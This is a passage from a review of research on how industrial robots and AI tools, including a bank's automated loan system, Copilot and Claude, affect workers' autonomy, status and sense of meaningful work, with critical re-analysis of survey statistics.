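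### When the machine makes the decision

While the AI in these call centres left people with the difficult part of the job, a large banking group in Germany gave AI the part that its loan consultants were proudest of. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) studied the bank in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence*, using the pseudonyms Main Finance for the bank and CleverLoan for the system. In 2019 they interviewed 39 consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the system's supplier.

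The bank's earlier software, from the same supplier, recommended decisions that consultants could change or ignore. The version introduced in 2017 decided on its own whether to grant personal loans of up to $100,000, and on what terms. It adjusted its criteria over time based on which customers repaid. Consultants could not overrule it or see how it reached a decision.

Strich and colleagues explain the change with an imaginary customer called Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house. Under the old process, his consultant, Sarah, who has known him for years, notices that he is sometimes overdrawn and still owes money to another bank, but trusts him and approves the loan. This takes several meetings over about a month. Under the new process, Sarah types in Tim's details, and within minutes the system rejects him and gives her a guide to explaining the rejection. Tim offers to pay more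 interest, but Sarah can do nothing for him.

Consultants who had made their own decisions took the change badly. They had thought of themselves as problem solvers and "creative artists", and one compared the old job to being a town's mayor or pastor, someone people could always turn to for advice. Now many felt like data entry assistants. Some also thought the profession had lost status, partly because people with much less training could now do the work.

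Loan consultants who had come from the bank's front desk or were new to the bank saw the same system, CleverLoan, as an opportunity. It let them do the job after a short training course. Those from the front desk had previously greeted customers and filled in transfer forms. One consultant was pleased that consultants could no longer make a mistake over a loan, and said that accompanying the customer was what mattered.

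| | Experienced consultants | Newer consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Previous work | Granted loans on their own judgement | Worked at the front desk or outside the bank |
| Work with CleverLoan | Enter data and pass on its decisions | Enter data and pass on its decisions |
| View of themselves before | Decision-makers who solved customers' problems | Friendly helpers who gave a first impression of the bank |
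| View of themselves after | Data entry assistants | Consultants who guide customers through a loan |

The two groups had the same duties, so the duties alone can't explain why they felt so differently. The consultants with years of experience lost more, as Scripter's argument about personal history predicts. But the newer consultants had never made loan decisions themselves. They were comparing work with CleverLoan to work at the front desk, and some of them might have enjoyed the old consultant's job even more. Their satisfaction is evidence that the new job was better than their last one, but the consultant's job may still have lost something of value.

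The study examines professional identity, meaning how people answer the questions "Who am I?" and "What do I do?" at work. It does not measure meaningfulness, but the supplier's former chief executive recalled a reaction among the consultants that touched on both. He said they had defined themselves by their authority to lend and began to ask what the point of their being there was.

Part of the loss seems to come from consultants no longer being able to overrule the software. They had kept their authority while it only gave advice, and the complaints that Strich and colleagues report are about losing that authority. Consultants also still had to give customers refusals that they had not decided on and could not fully explain. This is an example of the accountability without control that worried Sadeghian and Hassenzahl.

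It would be hard for the bank to give all that control back. It had blamed high default rates on its consultants' inconsistent and subjective decisions, and after CleverLoan arrived, fewer borrowers defaulted and customers got an answer immediately. Sarah's knowledge of Tim made her work rewarding, but another customer with the same finances and no friend at the bank might not have got a loan. As a compromise, the bank could let consultants send a limited number of cases for a second review, with their reasons. Consultants could then use their judgement in some cases, and the bank could check whether it was sound.

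According to an account of the study in Big Think, an online magazine, some experienced consultants chose on their own initiative to spend as little time as they could on loan applications. They turned to other financial services, where their expertise still made a difference. The bank planned to extend AI to commercial loans, construction finance and securities, which would leave them fewer such services to turn to.

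The pharmacy robot widened the gap between groups of workers because technicians could control it and assistants could not, while CleverLoan narrowed the gap at the bank because nobody could control the system and experience no longer mattered much. In both workplaces, people judged their new position partly by comparing themselves with nearby colleagues, so the average meaningfulness score could have stayed the same while some people's jobs got much better and others' got much worse.

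### The same assistant in different roles

Employees have more freedom with a general-purpose assistant than the loan consultants had with CleverLoan. One multinational company gave 802 employees a licence to try Microsoft 365 Copilot, which brings generative AI into programs such as Word and Outlook, and 357 of them answered a survey about it. Researchers used their written answers to describe three types of user:

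- *Efficiency seekers* saw Copilot as a simple tool for getting through tasks.
- *Pragmatic integrators* treated it as a smarter kind of assistant.
- *Collaborative optimisers* thought of it as a teammate with something like an expert's knowledge.

All three types had the same software from the same employer, which is further evidence that a product's name or marketing does not determine whether people regard it as a colleague. The researchers connect the differences to how much discretion people had over their tasks, how the company organised the work, and how people saw their own role and expertise. They also found that writing instructions for Copilot could make people reflect on what a task was for. For example, a project manager who had to specify what an absent director needs to decide would think more about the purpose of a meeting summary than one who just asked for "a summary of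 the meeting".

The types are simplified, and few people will match one exactly. They also do not show that seeing Copilot as a teammate makes work more meaningful. People with interesting projects may be more likely to see it that way because they have more to discuss with it than someone who mostly schedules meetings. More than half of the licence holders did not answer, and many of them may have hardly used Copilot.

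In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and carried out 53 interviews. It published the results that December. Staff said they asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague. Some liked not having to interrupt anyone, but a senior engineer was sorry that junior staff came by less often. Some staff missed writing code themselves or worried about losing the skill they needed to check Claude's work, while others found they had mainly enjoyed having the finished program.

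These engineers used AI for longer and more complex work than the participants in most experiments, so their experience is closer to that of people who work with agents in late 2026. But Anthropic sells the product it asked them about, and people who chose to work for an AI company may be unusually willing to give up parts of their job to AI. Their regrets are more informative than their enthusiasm because they had little reason to exaggerate their regrets.

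The senior engineer's remark also points to a loss that the person using AI might not notice. The junior engineer still gets an answer, perhaps a faster one, but the senior engineer loses the satisfaction of teaching. A study of how the junior engineer feels about using Claude would not include the senior engineer.

### What workers expect

Ghosh and colleagues, whose filmed meetings showed how a voice assistant could take credit from a team lead, also interviewed 24 people about their own jobs between January and April 2024. The participants were eight IT workers, eight doctors and eight service workers (waiters, floor leaders, a bartender and a cook), and each interview lasted about an hour. Participants first described their current job, then imagined doing it with an AI of their choice.

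The results are therefore mostly predictions about machines that participants had imagined. A waiter, for example, might picture a robot that carried plates and never dropped one. All the IT workers already used tools such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, but only two of the service workers had tried ChatGPT.

| Number of participants, out of eight | IT | Service | Healthcare |
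|---|---|---|---|
| Found their job meaningful in 2024 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Expected it to be meaningful with AI | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Expected to keep or gain autonomy | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Expected less contact with colleagues | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Expected no change in social image | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Expected less credit for their work | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Most participants thought AI would leave their jobs about as meaningful as before. Doctors would still be responsible for patients, and waiters who liked meeting people would still meet them. The three service workers who found their jobs routine expected them to stay boring.

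The paper's best-known contrast, as stated in the abstract, is that IT and healthcare workers expect their social image to suffer, while service workers expect theirs to improve. All eight service workers did think that people would respect them more for being able to work with AI. But the abstract overstates the other groups' answers, since five of the eight IT workers and six of the eight doctors expected no change. Ghosh and colleagues counted a group as expecting a decline if its answers were split between "no change" and "decline", reasoning that even a few worried people indicate a risk.

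One IT worker thought that AI would soon be too common to affect anyone's image. He said that forty years ago people might have thought a colleague with a laptop was getting all the help, but nobody thinks so now. He also worried that colleagues who believed AI was doing his work might stop talking to him and go straight to the AI. Even if using AI stops affecting people's image, as he expects, his colleagues could still have less reason to consult him.

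The doctors were more worried about credit than about their public image. One said that doctors earn respect by remembering a detail of a patient's history that others have missed. If AI reminds everyone, patients benefit, but "the respect will be nothing great because we all remember the same thing". As with the loan consultants, a skill that sets people apart loses some of its value to them when a machine gives it to everyone, even if they are still just as good at it.

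Service workers disagreed about how AI would affect their contact with colleagues. Three thought it would leave them more time to talk to one another, while five expected to have fewer people to talk to. One of the five said that the point of working together was to talk and laugh, and called the prospect of working with a machine instead "so horrible". IT workers were more hopeful. They expected AI to answer technical questions and leave colleagues free to talk about more personal things. However, the Anthropic engineers' experience suggests that conversations between colleagues sometimes start with a technical question.

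Each group had only eight people, and most of the doctors were in Asia while most of the service workers were in Europe, so the differences between occupations may not hold more widely. The service workers' optimism also depends on what their role with the machine would be. In the hospital pharmacies, working with an impressive new robot raised people's status only if they could repair it and change its rules. The assistants had been mildly looking forward to the robot as a novelty. A waiter whose restaurant buys a serving robot could end up planning its routes and getting it moving again when it stops, or loading it with plates and waiting for somebody with a password.

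## Industrial robots and meaningfulness in European survey data

Case studies don't show whether what happened in one pharmacy or bank is typical. In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023) used surveys from 20 European countries to test whether people find their work less meaningful when their industry adds industrial robots, such as those that weld car bodies or pack boxes. The study appeared as a discussion paper in December 2023 and in the journal *Research Policy* in 2024. The researchers concluded that robots reduce both meaningfulness and autonomy. But the effect is small, and the best-known figure for it, a 6.8% fall in meaningfulness, is too high.

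### How the study linked workers to robots

The answers came from the European Working Conditions Surveys of 2010, 2015 and 2021, which interviewed different people each time. About 26,000 of the respondents worked in the 14 industries that the researchers could match to robot data. These industries included car-making, food and drink, farming, construction, and education and research. The researchers measured meaningfulness, competence and relatedness with essentially the same questions as Nikolova and Cnossen's earlier European study, so a high meaningfulness score again means that people often feel they do useful work and do it well. The autonomy measure was narrower than in that study, covering only whether people can choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed. The researchers scaled each measure to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

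The robot counts came from the International Federation of Robotics, an association of robot producers. For each industry in each country, the researchers calculated how many robots it had added per 10,000 workers over the four years ending the year before the survey. They used workforce size in 2000 for every period, because otherwise an industry that laid people off would have appeared to gain robots. In 2020 the average ranged from about one robot per 10,000 workers in construction to 629 in vehicle manufacturing.

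### Using robots abroad to predict robots at home

Simply comparing industries could be misleading. For example, if Spanish food factories cannot find enough staff, they might buy robots, and their overstretched workers might also find the job less rewarding. Meaningfulness would then fall as robots spread, even if the robots were not the cause.

Nikolova and colleagues dealt with this problem by using an *instrumental variable*, something that affects the supposed cause but has no other connection with the outcome. Their variable was robot growth in the same industry in the other 19 countries. They used it to predict robot growth in, say, Spanish food factories, then tested whether people found their work less meaningful where the predicted growth was higher. A staff shortage in Spain has little effect on how many robots food factories buy in other countries, so it should not influence the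 prediction.

The method works only if robot growth abroad predicts robot growth at home, which it does strongly. It also requires that robot growth abroad be related to how meaningful people at home find their work only through the robots at home. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot test this second condition, and there are two reasons to doubt it.

Some changes affect an industry in every country at once. Cheap imports, for example, could lead metal firms across Europe both to automate and to cut costs in ways that make the work worse. Adjusting for how easily each industry's work could move abroad shrank the estimated effect on meaningfulness by about a third.

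Industries also differ in lasting ways that the analysis does not adjust for, although it does adjust for country, survey year and workers' characteristics, including education and occupation. Vehicle makers add many robots in most countries, while education and research add few. If factory work was already less meaningful before the robots arrived, robot growth abroad would predict low meaningfulness at home even if the robots had changed nothing. Nikolova and colleagues cite evidence for this concern from Gorny and Woodard, who found that people in easily automated jobs were less satisfied because the work was monotonous and seemed to have little meaning, not because they feared losing it to a machine.

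The instrumental variable gave a larger estimated effect than the simple comparison (coefficients of −0.46 and −0.26), and the researchers infer that the simple comparison understated the harm. But the instrument relies on what an industry has in common across countries, so it may also pick up more of the lasting differences between industries. Comparing each industry only with its own past would remove these differences. Average meaningfulness within industries was fairly stable across the three surveys while the number of robots grew, although an effect as small as the researchers' estimate would be hard to see in averages.

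### How large is the effect?

The researchers calculate that doubling robotization lowers meaningfulness by 0.9%, autonomy by 1%, competence by 0.6% and relatedness by 0.3%. The results for meaningfulness and autonomy held up when they left out one country at a time or changed which factors they adjusted for. The results for competence and relatedness became too small to distinguish from zero once they adjusted for how easily the work could move abroad. Competence is also the weakest measure, as it was in the earlier study, and the 2021 survey left out some of the questions used to measure it.

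In the earlier European data, support from colleagues and bosses was the need most closely associated with meaningfulness. If robots made work less meaningful mainly by weakening that support, relatedness should have fallen clearly, but the result for relatedness was small.

"Doubling robotization" here means doubling the pace of growth, for example adding 20 robots per 10,000 workers in four years instead of 10. The percentages are also hard to interpret because they are relative to an average that the researchers set at 50. If they had set it at 100 with the same standard deviation, the same loss would have been half as large in percentage terms.

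To see what the results imply, it helps to know how the researchers entered robots into their model. A few industries added far more robots than the rest, so the researchers did not use the raw number added, *x*, but a transformation of it called the inverse hyperbolic sine:

**asinh(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1))**

Except when *x* is very small, this behaves like a logarithm, so going from 10 added robots to 20 counts the same as going from 100 to 200. Meaningfulness falls by 0.459 points for each unit of the transformed measure. Doubling *x* adds about 0.69 units, which lowers meaningfulness by 0.32 points, equal to 0.03 standard deviations or 0.6% of 50. The published 0.9% comes from multiplying the effect of a 1% increase by 100, a shortcut that is less accurate for larger increases.

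The headline figure comes from using the same shortcut for a much larger increase in robots. In 2020 the food and drink industry had 74 robots per 10,000 workers and the vehicle industry had 629, which is 750% more. The researchers multiplied 750 by 0.009 and concluded that meaningfulness would fall by 6.8% if food and drink caught up. This assumes that every additional robot has the same effect, although in their own model each one matters less than the one before. It also applies a result about robots added over four years to the total number in use.

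The model itself gives different answers, depending on what "catching up" means:

| Scenario for the food and drink industry | Fall in meaningfulness (points) | As a percentage of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Published calculation | 3.4 | 6.8% |
| Adds robots as fast as vehicle makers did in 2016–2020 (171 per 10,000 workers instead of 20) | 1.0 | 2.0% |
| Goes from 74 to 629 within four years, compared with its actual growth | 1.5 | 3.1% |
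| Goes from 74 to 629 within four years, compared with adding none | 3.2 | 6.4% |

The second row is the most realistic comparison and implies a fall of about 2%, or a tenth of a standard deviation. The last row comes close to the published figure only by coincidence. It is based on the industry adding 555 robots per 10,000 workers in four years, more than three times the average increase even among vehicle makers.

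The same shortcut produces a 13% fall if farming matched the plastics, chemicals and glass industry, and a 3.5% fall for the "typical worker" between 2005 and 2020. Another problem with the 3.5% figure is that it assumes robotization grew by 389%, which is a simple average of the growth rates of the 14 industries. Mining raises that average because it went from 0.4 robots per 10,000 workers to 11, an increase of 2,600%. Without mining, the average is about 219%. *Robots make your work less meaningful*, an article the researchers wrote for Brookings, repeats the 6.8% figure and calls it "staggering".

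Comparing industries with typical differences in robot growth gives a fairer sense of the size of the effect. Where the transformed measure of robot growth was one standard deviation higher, meaningfulness was about 0.08 standard deviations lower. That is similar to the effect of the AI label in the slogan experiment, but it would matter more if robots caused it, because it concerns people's whole jobs.

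The transformation also treats adding one robot per 10,000 workers instead of none as equal to adding 241 instead of 100, which is a strong assumption for industries with hardly any robots. Builders seem unlikely to notice one robot among 10,000 of them as much as car workers would notice 141 more. If the estimates depend heavily on industries near zero, they may partly reflect the type of industry rather than the effect of robots.

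### Who loses autonomy and who loses meaning

Nikolova and colleagues report that robots lowered meaningfulness to much the same extent whatever people's tasks, skills, age or gender, whereas the loss of autonomy fell on particular groups. The table converts their estimates into points lost or gained when the pace of robot growth doubles:

| Group | Meaningfulness | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Makes repetitive hand or arm movements | −0.33 | −0.59 |
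| Does not | −0.27 | −0.08 |
| Works with a computer | −0.25 | +0.14 |
| Does not | −0.32 | −0.90 |
| Deals with customers, patients or pupils | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Does not | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| Has a degree | −0.48 | −0.11 |
| Does not | −0.27 | −0.45 |

People who make repetitive movements account for nearly all the loss of autonomy. A packer who has to keep up with a robot arm cannot choose the speed or order of the work. People who work with computers lost no autonomy, and the researchers say this is because these workers control the machines. That would fit the hospital pharmacies, where the staff who could reprogram the robot gained from it. But the survey question covers any work with a computer, so the group also includes accountants at car companies who never work with robots. Teaching a packer to program the robot might restore the packer's autonomy, but this result does not show that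 it would.

The loss of meaningfulness was less uniform than the researchers' summary suggests. It was about twice as large among people who deal with customers, patients or pupils, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between people with and without a degree is less certain. The researchers compared many groups, so one or two such differences could appear by chance.

The two columns also indicate that if robots make work less meaningful, something other than lost control must be involved. Computer users kept their autonomy but still lost meaning, and graduates lost little autonomy but more meaning than any other group in the table. The researchers suggest that people find meaning in the goals they pursue through their tasks, not in the tasks themselves. Alternatively, people may rate work in robot-heavy industries as less meaningful for reasons unrelated to robots.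 In that case, the gap would also appear among office staff who never deal with the machines.

The loss of autonomy had almost disappeared by the 2021 survey, while the loss of meaningfulness had not. Workers may have adapted and learned to use the robots to their advantage. However, the pandemic forced the survey to switch from face-to-face to telephone interviews, and 54% of respondents had a degree, compared with about 30% in the earlier surveys. Because graduates had lost little autonomy, this change in respondents could explain much of the apparent recovery in autonomy.

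Fear of losing one's job may also explain some of the loss of meaning, but not all of it, because robots lowered meaningfulness about as much among people without that fear. People who thought they might lose their job within six months scored 2.6 points lower on meaningfulness, about eight times the effect of doubling the pace of robot growth.

### Robots and the fear of replacement

Schwabe and Castellacci (2020) studied that fear more directly in *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, using surveys of 10,051 Norwegian workers from 2016 to 2019. Forty per cent said that a machine could do some of their current tasks. A typical difference in robot growth between local industries raised that share by only 2.6 percentage points. The results therefore don't support the abstract, which attributes all of these answers to recent automation.

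Believing that a machine could do some of one's tasks lowered job satisfaction by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and only workers without a degree showed a clear effect. That drop is nearly a standard deviation, which seems too large for a belief that many people may hold calmly and some may even welcome.

The method may explain the size of the effect. Schwabe and Castellacci also used an instrumental variable, the growth of robots in the worker's own region and industry, and had to assume that robots affect satisfaction only by making people think that machines could replace them. If robots also reduce autonomy, as Nikolova and colleagues found, the estimate wrongly includes that harm in the effect of the belief. Schwabe and Castellacci reply that Norway had so few robots that most of the workers had only seen or heard about them. Such limited contact makes a direct effect less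 likely, but it also makes it harder to explain how robots could have changed so many people's satisfaction.

Yam and colleagues (2023) used several methods to study job insecurity. According to *Are robots wrecking the workplace?*, from the Terry College of Business at the University of Georgia, they found that engineering robots in a manufacturing setting increased workers' fears for their jobs. The workers also suffered more burnout and were more likely to snap at one another. People who lived in areas with many industrial robots were more worried about their jobs. In an experiment, reading articles about advances in robotics raised this worry even when the robots belonged to another field.

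The experiment shows that reading news about robots can worry people even when their own tasks have not changed. It does not show that a few minutes of reading leads to burnout, or that worried people find their work pointless. Incivility affects meaningfulness mainly by damaging relationships. A worker whose colleagues have become short-tempered gets less out of working with them, even if the robot has replaced nobody.

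### Safer work, but not clearly better work

The evidence on health and satisfaction is mixed. Nikolova and colleagues describe a study of the United States and Germany by Gihleb and colleagues (2022). Workplace injuries fell in American cities that adopted more robots, but mental health got worse and deaths related to drugs and alcohol rose. In Germany, work became less physically demanding and disabilities fell, with no clear change in workers' mental health, job satisfaction or life satisfaction.

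The German result is a reason not to assume that robots always make people unhappy at work. The study did not measure meaningfulness, so it doesn't contradict a loss of meaningfulness. Its findings on mental health are also disputed. Abeliansky and Beulmann used the same German survey and found that robots worsened mental health, mainly by making people worry about their jobs. They measured robots in a person's industry, while Gihleb and colleagues based exposure on the person's initial occupation, and this difference may have affected their results.

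Antón and colleagues compared European regions between 1995 and 2005. Robots made work more intense but had no clear effect on the physical environment or on workers' skills and discretion. The finding on discretion conflicts with the loss of autonomy in the later surveys, although regional averages could hide a loss among a small number of factory workers.

Robots spare some people heavy lifting. In *Just Another Cog in the Machine?*, Nikolova, Lepinteur and Cnossen (2023) used the 2010 and 2015 surveys and a similar instrumental variable to study whether better tasks take its place. They describe two possibilities. In one, robots take over whole tasks and leave people with more problem-solving and human contact. In the other, robots take over most of a process and leave people with the fragments that engineers could not automate. For example, a worker who used to fit car parts from start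 to finish might now just feed them into a machine and remove the ones it drops.

The results favoured the second possibility. Where robots spread faster, people did less physically demanding work but more routine work, with less problem-solving and learning. They also had less human contact, particularly if they had a degree. This counts against the hope that relief from hard labour automatically frees people for more interesting work. Nikolova, Lepinteur and Cnossen (2025) reach the same conclusions in the version published in *Economica*.

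The size of these changes is hard to judge. The researchers report percentages, such as 6% more routine work when robotization doubles, but they scaled their measures to average zero, and a percentage of roughly zero means little. Their measure of human contact mostly covers dealing with customers, including how often workers handle angry ones, which some workers would prefer to do less. The analysis again compares industries without adjusting for lasting differences between them. In Germany, by contrast, Dauth and colleagues found that most workers who kept their jobs after automation moved into less routine and more abstract tasks.

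### From a welding robot to an AI teammate

None of these surveys recorded whether respondents worked with a robot. In 2020 the metal industry had about one robot for every 100 workers, and even the vehicle industry had only about one for every 16, so many respondents may never have used one. In a scenario experiment, everyone at least considers the same machine, whereas an industry-level robot count groups welders who work beside a robot with canteen cooks, sales staff and accountants.

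Unlike an AI teammate, an industrial robot does not draft reports, answer a new employee's questions or take part in meetings, so it is unlikely to be credited with someone's ideas or replace a conversation with a colleague. The robot data therefore leave out some of the most plausible ways an AI teammate could affect meaningfulness. Because robots mostly take over routine manual work, the finding that graduates kept their autonomy is also weak evidence that graduates will keep it if their work consists of the writing and analysis that AI can now do.

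The studies also largely leave out the industries where people use AI most. Few service firms use industrial robots, so the researchers excluded most services, which employed about 63% of the people in the 2010 and 2015 surveys. Robot counts were among the least informative for finance and professional services, where many people now use AI every day. The last survey took place in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. In the Brookings article, the researchers write that it is unclear whether their findings will hold for newer technologies.

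The robot studies are more relevant to AI that controls the pace of physical work than to chat assistants. A warehouse system that sets which shelf a worker visits next, and how quickly, could reduce autonomy in much the same way as a robot on a packing line. Workers using a chat assistant that only responds to questions still set their own pace, unless their employer responds to the time saved by assigning more work.

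## Surveys of workers who use AI

Surveys of people who use AI software have more favourable results than the studies of industrial robots. AI users are usually at least as satisfied with their jobs as other employees, and in several surveys they also find their work more meaningful. However, AI users tend to have better jobs to begin with, and the surveys with the most representative samples mostly measured satisfaction, engagement or health rather than meaningfulness.

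### Satisfaction and engagement in Finland

In *AI and Worker Well-Being*, Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) analysed a survey of 5,742 employees that Statistics Finland, the national statistics office, ran in 2023. The sample represents all Finnish employees, and 71% of those invited took part. Respondents said whether their workplace used AI, such as chatbots, machine translation or speech recognition, and whether they worked with it themselves. They also rated their job satisfaction from 1 to 5 and responded to three statements about engagement, such as "I am enthusiastic about my work", though neither of these measures meaningfulness.

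The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. It compares AI users with employees whose workplaces had no AI, and it compares people who called AI fully essential to their work with everyone who did not use it.

| | No adjustment | Adjusted for worker, job and workplace | Also adjusted for development, colleagues and boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, AI users | +0.16 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
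| Satisfaction, AI fully essential | +0.21 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| Engagement, AI users | +0.25 | +0.12 | 0.00 |
| Engagement, AI fully essential | +0.46 | +0.36 | +0.19 |

AI users were more satisfied and more engaged than other workers, but they were also more likely to be managers or professionals and to have a university education. After the researchers accounted for such differences, the gap in satisfaction was small enough to be due to chance. They conclude that AI use has no systematic relationship with job satisfaction, although users are more engaged.

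The survey's finding on satisfaction is weaker evidence of no effect than its size suggests, because only 9% of respondents used AI in their own work. Another 19% had it at their workplace but did not use it, and 71% reported no AI at their workplace. AI was fully essential to the work of 99 people, by their own account. With so few users, the analysis would detect a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations a little less than half the time, and less than one time in five among the 99. Most of the effects found in the large scenario experiments and the robot surveys are about 0.1 standard deviations.

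After the first set of adjustments, the margin of error for AI users runs from a loss of 0.04 standard deviations to a gain of 0.17. A big drop in satisfaction among Finnish AI users in 2023 therefore looks unlikely, but a modest gain is possible.

The last column of the table also adjusts for people's opportunities to develop at work, their relations with colleagues and their boss's support. After this adjustment, the typical AI user was no more engaged than anyone else. Perhaps good employers offer both AI and chances to learn, and AI itself adds nothing. But if using AI is what gives people the chance to learn, the adjustment hides a real benefit. A single survey is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The 99 intensive users were still more engaged, but the margin of error for that difference only just excludes zero.

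Fear of replacement was more strongly linked to workers' satisfaction than AI use was. About 16% of AI users thought that technology might soon replace their work, compared with 5% of people in workplaces without AI. Users who saw this threat were about a third of a standard deviation less satisfied than users who did not. About 8% of the whole workforce felt threatened in both 2018 and 2023.

Bryson and colleagues suggest that Finland's high trust and strong safety nets may soften the effects of AI. That is plausible, but testing it would require data from more than one country. ETLA's *AI Has a Neutral or Even Positive Association with the Well-Being* (2026), a summary from the Finnish institute where two of the researchers work, adds that the patterns may change as more people use AI.

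*AI and Stress* (Dang and Huynh, 2026), another Finnish study, compared AI users with otherwise similar non-users. It found that using AI raised the share of people reporting stress by 4.4 percentage points, from a baseline of about 17%. The increase was concentrated among men, union members and people who did not supervise others. This is compatible with the findings on engagement, since a demanding project can make someone both more enthusiastic and more stressed. However, the study could match people only on what the survey recorded, so it cannot rule out that employers gave AI to teams that were already under pressure.

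### Germany, the United Kingdom and other countries

Giuntella, Konig and Stella (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, had an advantage over the Finnish research because they could follow German workers from 2000 to 2020. They compared the change in well-being in occupations exposed to AI with the change in other occupations. This method removes lasting differences between jobs, which the European robot studies left in. For example, if average life satisfaction rose from 7.0 to 7.2 among exposed workers and from 6.5 to 6.7 among the rest, exposed workers would be more satisfied throughout, but the method would find no effect of AI because both groups gained 0.2.

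The two groups had followed similar paths before AI became widely available. The researchers found no sizeable harm to exposed workers' well-being or mental health after that. These workers' physical health may have improved slightly, perhaps because their jobs became less physically demanding. Stella, quoted in HCAMag's *AI's impact on employee wellbeing, according to science*, said there was "little evidence that AI adoption has undermined workers' well-being on average".

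The data end two years before ChatGPT came out, so they provide little evidence about generative AI. The researchers also inferred exposure from people's occupations. If only one in ten accountants used AI and it made those users miserable, the average for accountants would hardly change.

The best evidence on meaningfulness from a large national survey comes from the United Kingdom. *From technology exposure to job quality* (Soffia, Leiva-Granados and colleagues, 2024) used a survey of nearly 5,000 employees. According to Nikolova, employees exposed to AI software reported more meaningful work, more autonomy and better prospects for pay and promotion, but also more job insecurity.

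The Institute for the Future of Work, which published the research, concludes that persistent insecurity cancels out many of the potential gains in job quality. Its earlier analysis had linked AI software to a lower quality of life. For example, a financial analyst might find her work more interesting since her employer introduced AI, but worry about how long she will be needed. A survey that measured only meaningfulness would then make AI look better for her than it is.

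Soffia and colleagues found little evidence that AI and automation relieve people of routine work. So if AI users in the UK do find their jobs more meaningful, relief from dull tasks is probably not the main reason. They may have gained autonomy, or had more interesting jobs from the start.

A survey's definition of AI also affects its results. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, found that people exposed to AI were slightly less satisfied with their lives and felt slightly less financially secure. Its measure of exposure included software that assigns work and tracks employees. By contrast, Bather and colleagues counted the tasks for which Americans used AI themselves, and found that heavier users were more satisfied with their lives. The studies differ in many other ways, but an employee who asks a chatbot for help has much more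 control than a courier who gets orders from an app.

*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Nakavachara, 2025), which has the same title as the Finnish study, uses data from an early 2022 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The survey covered manufacturing and finance workers in seven countries, all at companies that had adopted AI. AI users were 21 percentage points more likely than non-users to say that AI had improved enjoyment of the job.

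But the two groups answered different questions. Users said how AI had changed their own enjoyment of work, while non-users said how it had changed the enjoyment of workers in their company. Non-users had to guess how their colleagues felt and might reasonably answer "don't know", which counted as no improvement. This difference in wording may account for some of the 21 points.

Older workers reported fewer benefits. About 65% of those born between 1981 and 1996 said AI had made their jobs more enjoyable, compared with about 50% of those born before 1981. This difference would follow from Scripter's argument about personal history, but older workers were also less likely to use AI, and the survey had no question about what they had lost.

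### Smaller surveys that measure meaningfulness

Several smaller surveys of employees measure meaningfulness directly, and their results are more positive. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being*, surveyed 360 Chinese employees three times, two weeks apart. Participants first reported how often they used AI, then how meaningful and engaging they found their work, and finally how they felt at work. Employees whose AI use was one standard deviation higher rated their work about 0.35 standard deviations more meaningful, on average.

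Sun, Hu and Su (2026), in *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age*, found a similar pattern among 516 Chinese knowledge workers surveyed between January and April 2025. Those who collaborated more with AI found their work more meaningful, felt more confident about their creativity and were more engaged.

These relationships may exist without AI making anyone's work more meaningful. One reason is selection. For example, in a group of 100 designers, half might rate their work 8 out of 10 for meaningfulness and half might rate it 6. If those who rate it 8 are quicker to try new tools, 40 of them might use AI, compared with 10 of the others. The average rating would then be 7.6 among AI users and 6.4 among non-users, even though AI had changed nobody's rating.

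The recruitment methods could worsen selection bias. Zhang and colleagues used an online survey platform and accepted only people who regularly used AI at work, so people who had tried AI, disliked it and stopped would not have qualified. Three quarters of the participants were aged 31 to 35, half worked in information technology, and about two thirds used AI for at least three hours a day. Sun and colleagues asked participants to recruit others, so people who enjoyed working with AI may have brought in friends who felt the same.

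The other reason is shared-method bias, which also affected some of the research on loneliness. Each person reported both their AI use and how meaningful they found their work. Spacing the surveys two weeks apart reduces the influence of a passing mood, but not the influence of a lasting tendency to give positive answers.

Zhang's data show signs of this problem. Participants rated how often they used AI and estimated their daily hours of use. The frequency ratings, which included how often people "proactively" turned to AI, had a correlation of 0.34 with meaningfulness, compared with only 0.10 for daily hours. If using AI made work more meaningful, hours of use should probably matter too. The frequency ratings may partly measure initiative, and people who take the initiative may find more meaning in their work with or without AI.

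Zhang and colleagues asked about AI use first but did not measure meaningfulness at the start, so their study, like the Taiwanese study of loneliness, does not settle what caused what. Researchers would need to ask about both each time and check whether people found their work more meaningful after they began to use AI more.

Zhang and colleagues also report that AI use was more strongly linked to meaningfulness when people collaborated well with AI. However, they asked how far AI took part in decisions and problem-solving, not how well the collaboration went. In the writing experiments, people who left the decisions to AI took less pride in the result. Employees who say AI takes part in their decisions may still be making the final choice, or they may simply be enthusiastic about AI.

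The paper's tables are also inconsistent, with one showing that heavier AI users felt worse at work and another that they felt better. The averages suggest that the researchers swapped the labels for well-being and collaboration somewhere in the analysis. The swap would not affect the basic link between AI use and meaningfulness, but it makes the collaboration results hard to rely on.

### Is a moderate amount of AI best?

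Some studies suggest that people are more satisfied when they have a moderate amount of AI at work than when they have very little or a great deal. This may be because the first uses of AI remove tedious chores, while later ones take over tasks that people value or make them fear for their jobs.

Bryson and colleagues review three such studies. Chiong and Xie (2024) analysed millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. After the release of ChatGPT, satisfaction improved most in occupations with moderate exposure to AI, especially satisfaction with pay and changes in tasks. Schulz and colleagues (2025), who according to Bryson and colleagues also used Glassdoor reviews, found that satisfaction was higher at companies that adopted AI moderately and lower at those that adopted it intensively. Companies that did a lot of research could adopt more AI before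 satisfaction fell.

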